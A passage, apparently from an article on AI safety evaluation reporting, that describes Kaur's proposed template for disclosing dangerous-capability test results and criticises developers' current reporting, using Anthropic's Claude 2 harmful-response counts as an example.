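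- how often the same procedure detected the capability in models known to have it, and how often it seemed to find it in models without it
- every other test of the capability that the developer ran

For graded scores such as OpenAI's, readers need the score from each run and the scores of reference models on both sides of the threshold. If there is no dangerous reference model, the developer could publish each expert's estimate of how such a model would score. The individual answers from the survey of 14 experts would let readers build a danger hypothesis with a realistic spread, which they can't do from the thresholds alone.

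Kaur's reporting template includes most of these items, plus the prior odds and the cost ratio behind the decision. A reader who disagrees with either can substitute another value and see whether the conclusion changes. Kaur also wants developers to fix their decision criteria in advance and have independent evaluators check whether the design can support the intended claim.

Current practice falls far short of this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested, and none that described how the trials were related. Even an exact count can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from its model Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal, which implies a rate between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of prompts. But Anthropic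 sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would encounter.
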